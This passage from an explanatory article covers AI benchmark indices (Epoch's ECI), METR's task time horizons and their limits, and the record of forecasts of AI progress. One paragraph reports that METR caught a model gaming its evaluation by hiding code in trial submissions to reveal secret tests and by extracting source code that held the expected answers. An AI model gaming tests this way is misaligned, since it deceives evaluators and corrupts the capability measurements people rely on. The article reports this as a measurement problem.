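Here D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%, and a is the steepness of the curve. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

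The steepness helps to explain why some benchmarks fall much faster than others. If two invented benchmarks both have D = 150, the expected score rises from 5% to 95% over about 20 points of capability on the steeper one, with a = 0.3, and over about 59 points on the shallower one, with a = 0.1. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that speed, the same rise in expected score would take 17 months on the steeper benchmark and just over four years on the shallower one, although models improve at the same rate. A rapid rise in scores on one test is therefore poor evidence that progress has sped up.

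In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied a week later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that 174 is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

An index like this would have been useful in 2019, when readers could not tell from a list of records which gains were large. It also depends less on any single test than the GLUE average did. But one number still hides differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indices for the two subjects:

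| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

A customer who chose a programming model by overall score would have picked the one that was weaker at programming. By November GPT-6 Astra's overall score had changed to 169, probably because Epoch had added results and refitted the curves, so small gaps between scores should also be treated with some caution.

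The index also has the flaws of the tests that go into it, including contamination, and it cannot cover skills that no benchmark measures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### How long a task a model can do

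METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

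METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. The model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

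where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k describes how quickly success falls off with length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. These two figures give k ≈ 0.8, so the curve puts GPT-5's chance at about 36% on a task twice as long as its horizon and about 16% on one eight times as long.

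In 2025 METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold rise each year.

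A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a GLUE score, but METR can measure it reliably only if its task set includes enough hard tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set then had 228 tasks, 31 of them long, and only five of the long tasks had measured human times, as METR (2026) had acknowledged in January. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The November update added longer tasks.

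Cheating has also made results harder to interpret. METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Models in 2019 picked up shortcuts such as the word "not" from their training data, whereas a model that can run programs can look for new shortcuts during the test.

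ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of one 40-hour work week could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon estimates. More skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which could also affect the growth rate, but this has not been tested.

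*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal proportional increases in time horizon represent equal progress. Using results for 26 models, Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An apparent burst of progress while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range may have been partly an effect of measuring progress by task length.

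The tasks are also cleaner than most work because a computer must be able to check the results. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

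Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous. He found that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of office job a model can take over. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because people other than METR extrapolated the estimates, and METR itself warns that models do worse on messy work.

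### What forecasters expected after 2021

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from the forecasting company Hypermind. He reviewed the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025. Two of the four outcomes Steinhardt checked fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90% chance.

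The MATH forecast was too low because of one system. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, in the last two days of June. The best published score before that was 6.9%, so the forecast would have looked too high if Google had waited a week. The accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date can depend heavily on when a single team publishes.

A larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began that same month and ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, in the table, is a test of reading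 long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Better language models raised all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one mistake than four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four outcomes, but that calculation wrongly treats the outcomes as independent. The superforecasters expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

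Across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such programs, but predicting no change would have worked poorly for AI benchmarks.

Some forecasts since then have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. A reader commenting on tdo's posts pointed out that the best score in August was about 75%. It was 80.9% the following February. Because of the defects OpenAI found in the benchmark, it may have been impossible for any model to score 85% without having seen the answers.

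Extending the trend has worked better for time horizons so far. Earlier in 2026, Metavert projected from METR's data that models would manage week-long tasks by late 2026, and they did at about that time. Metavert also projected that they would manage month-long tasks in mid-2027.
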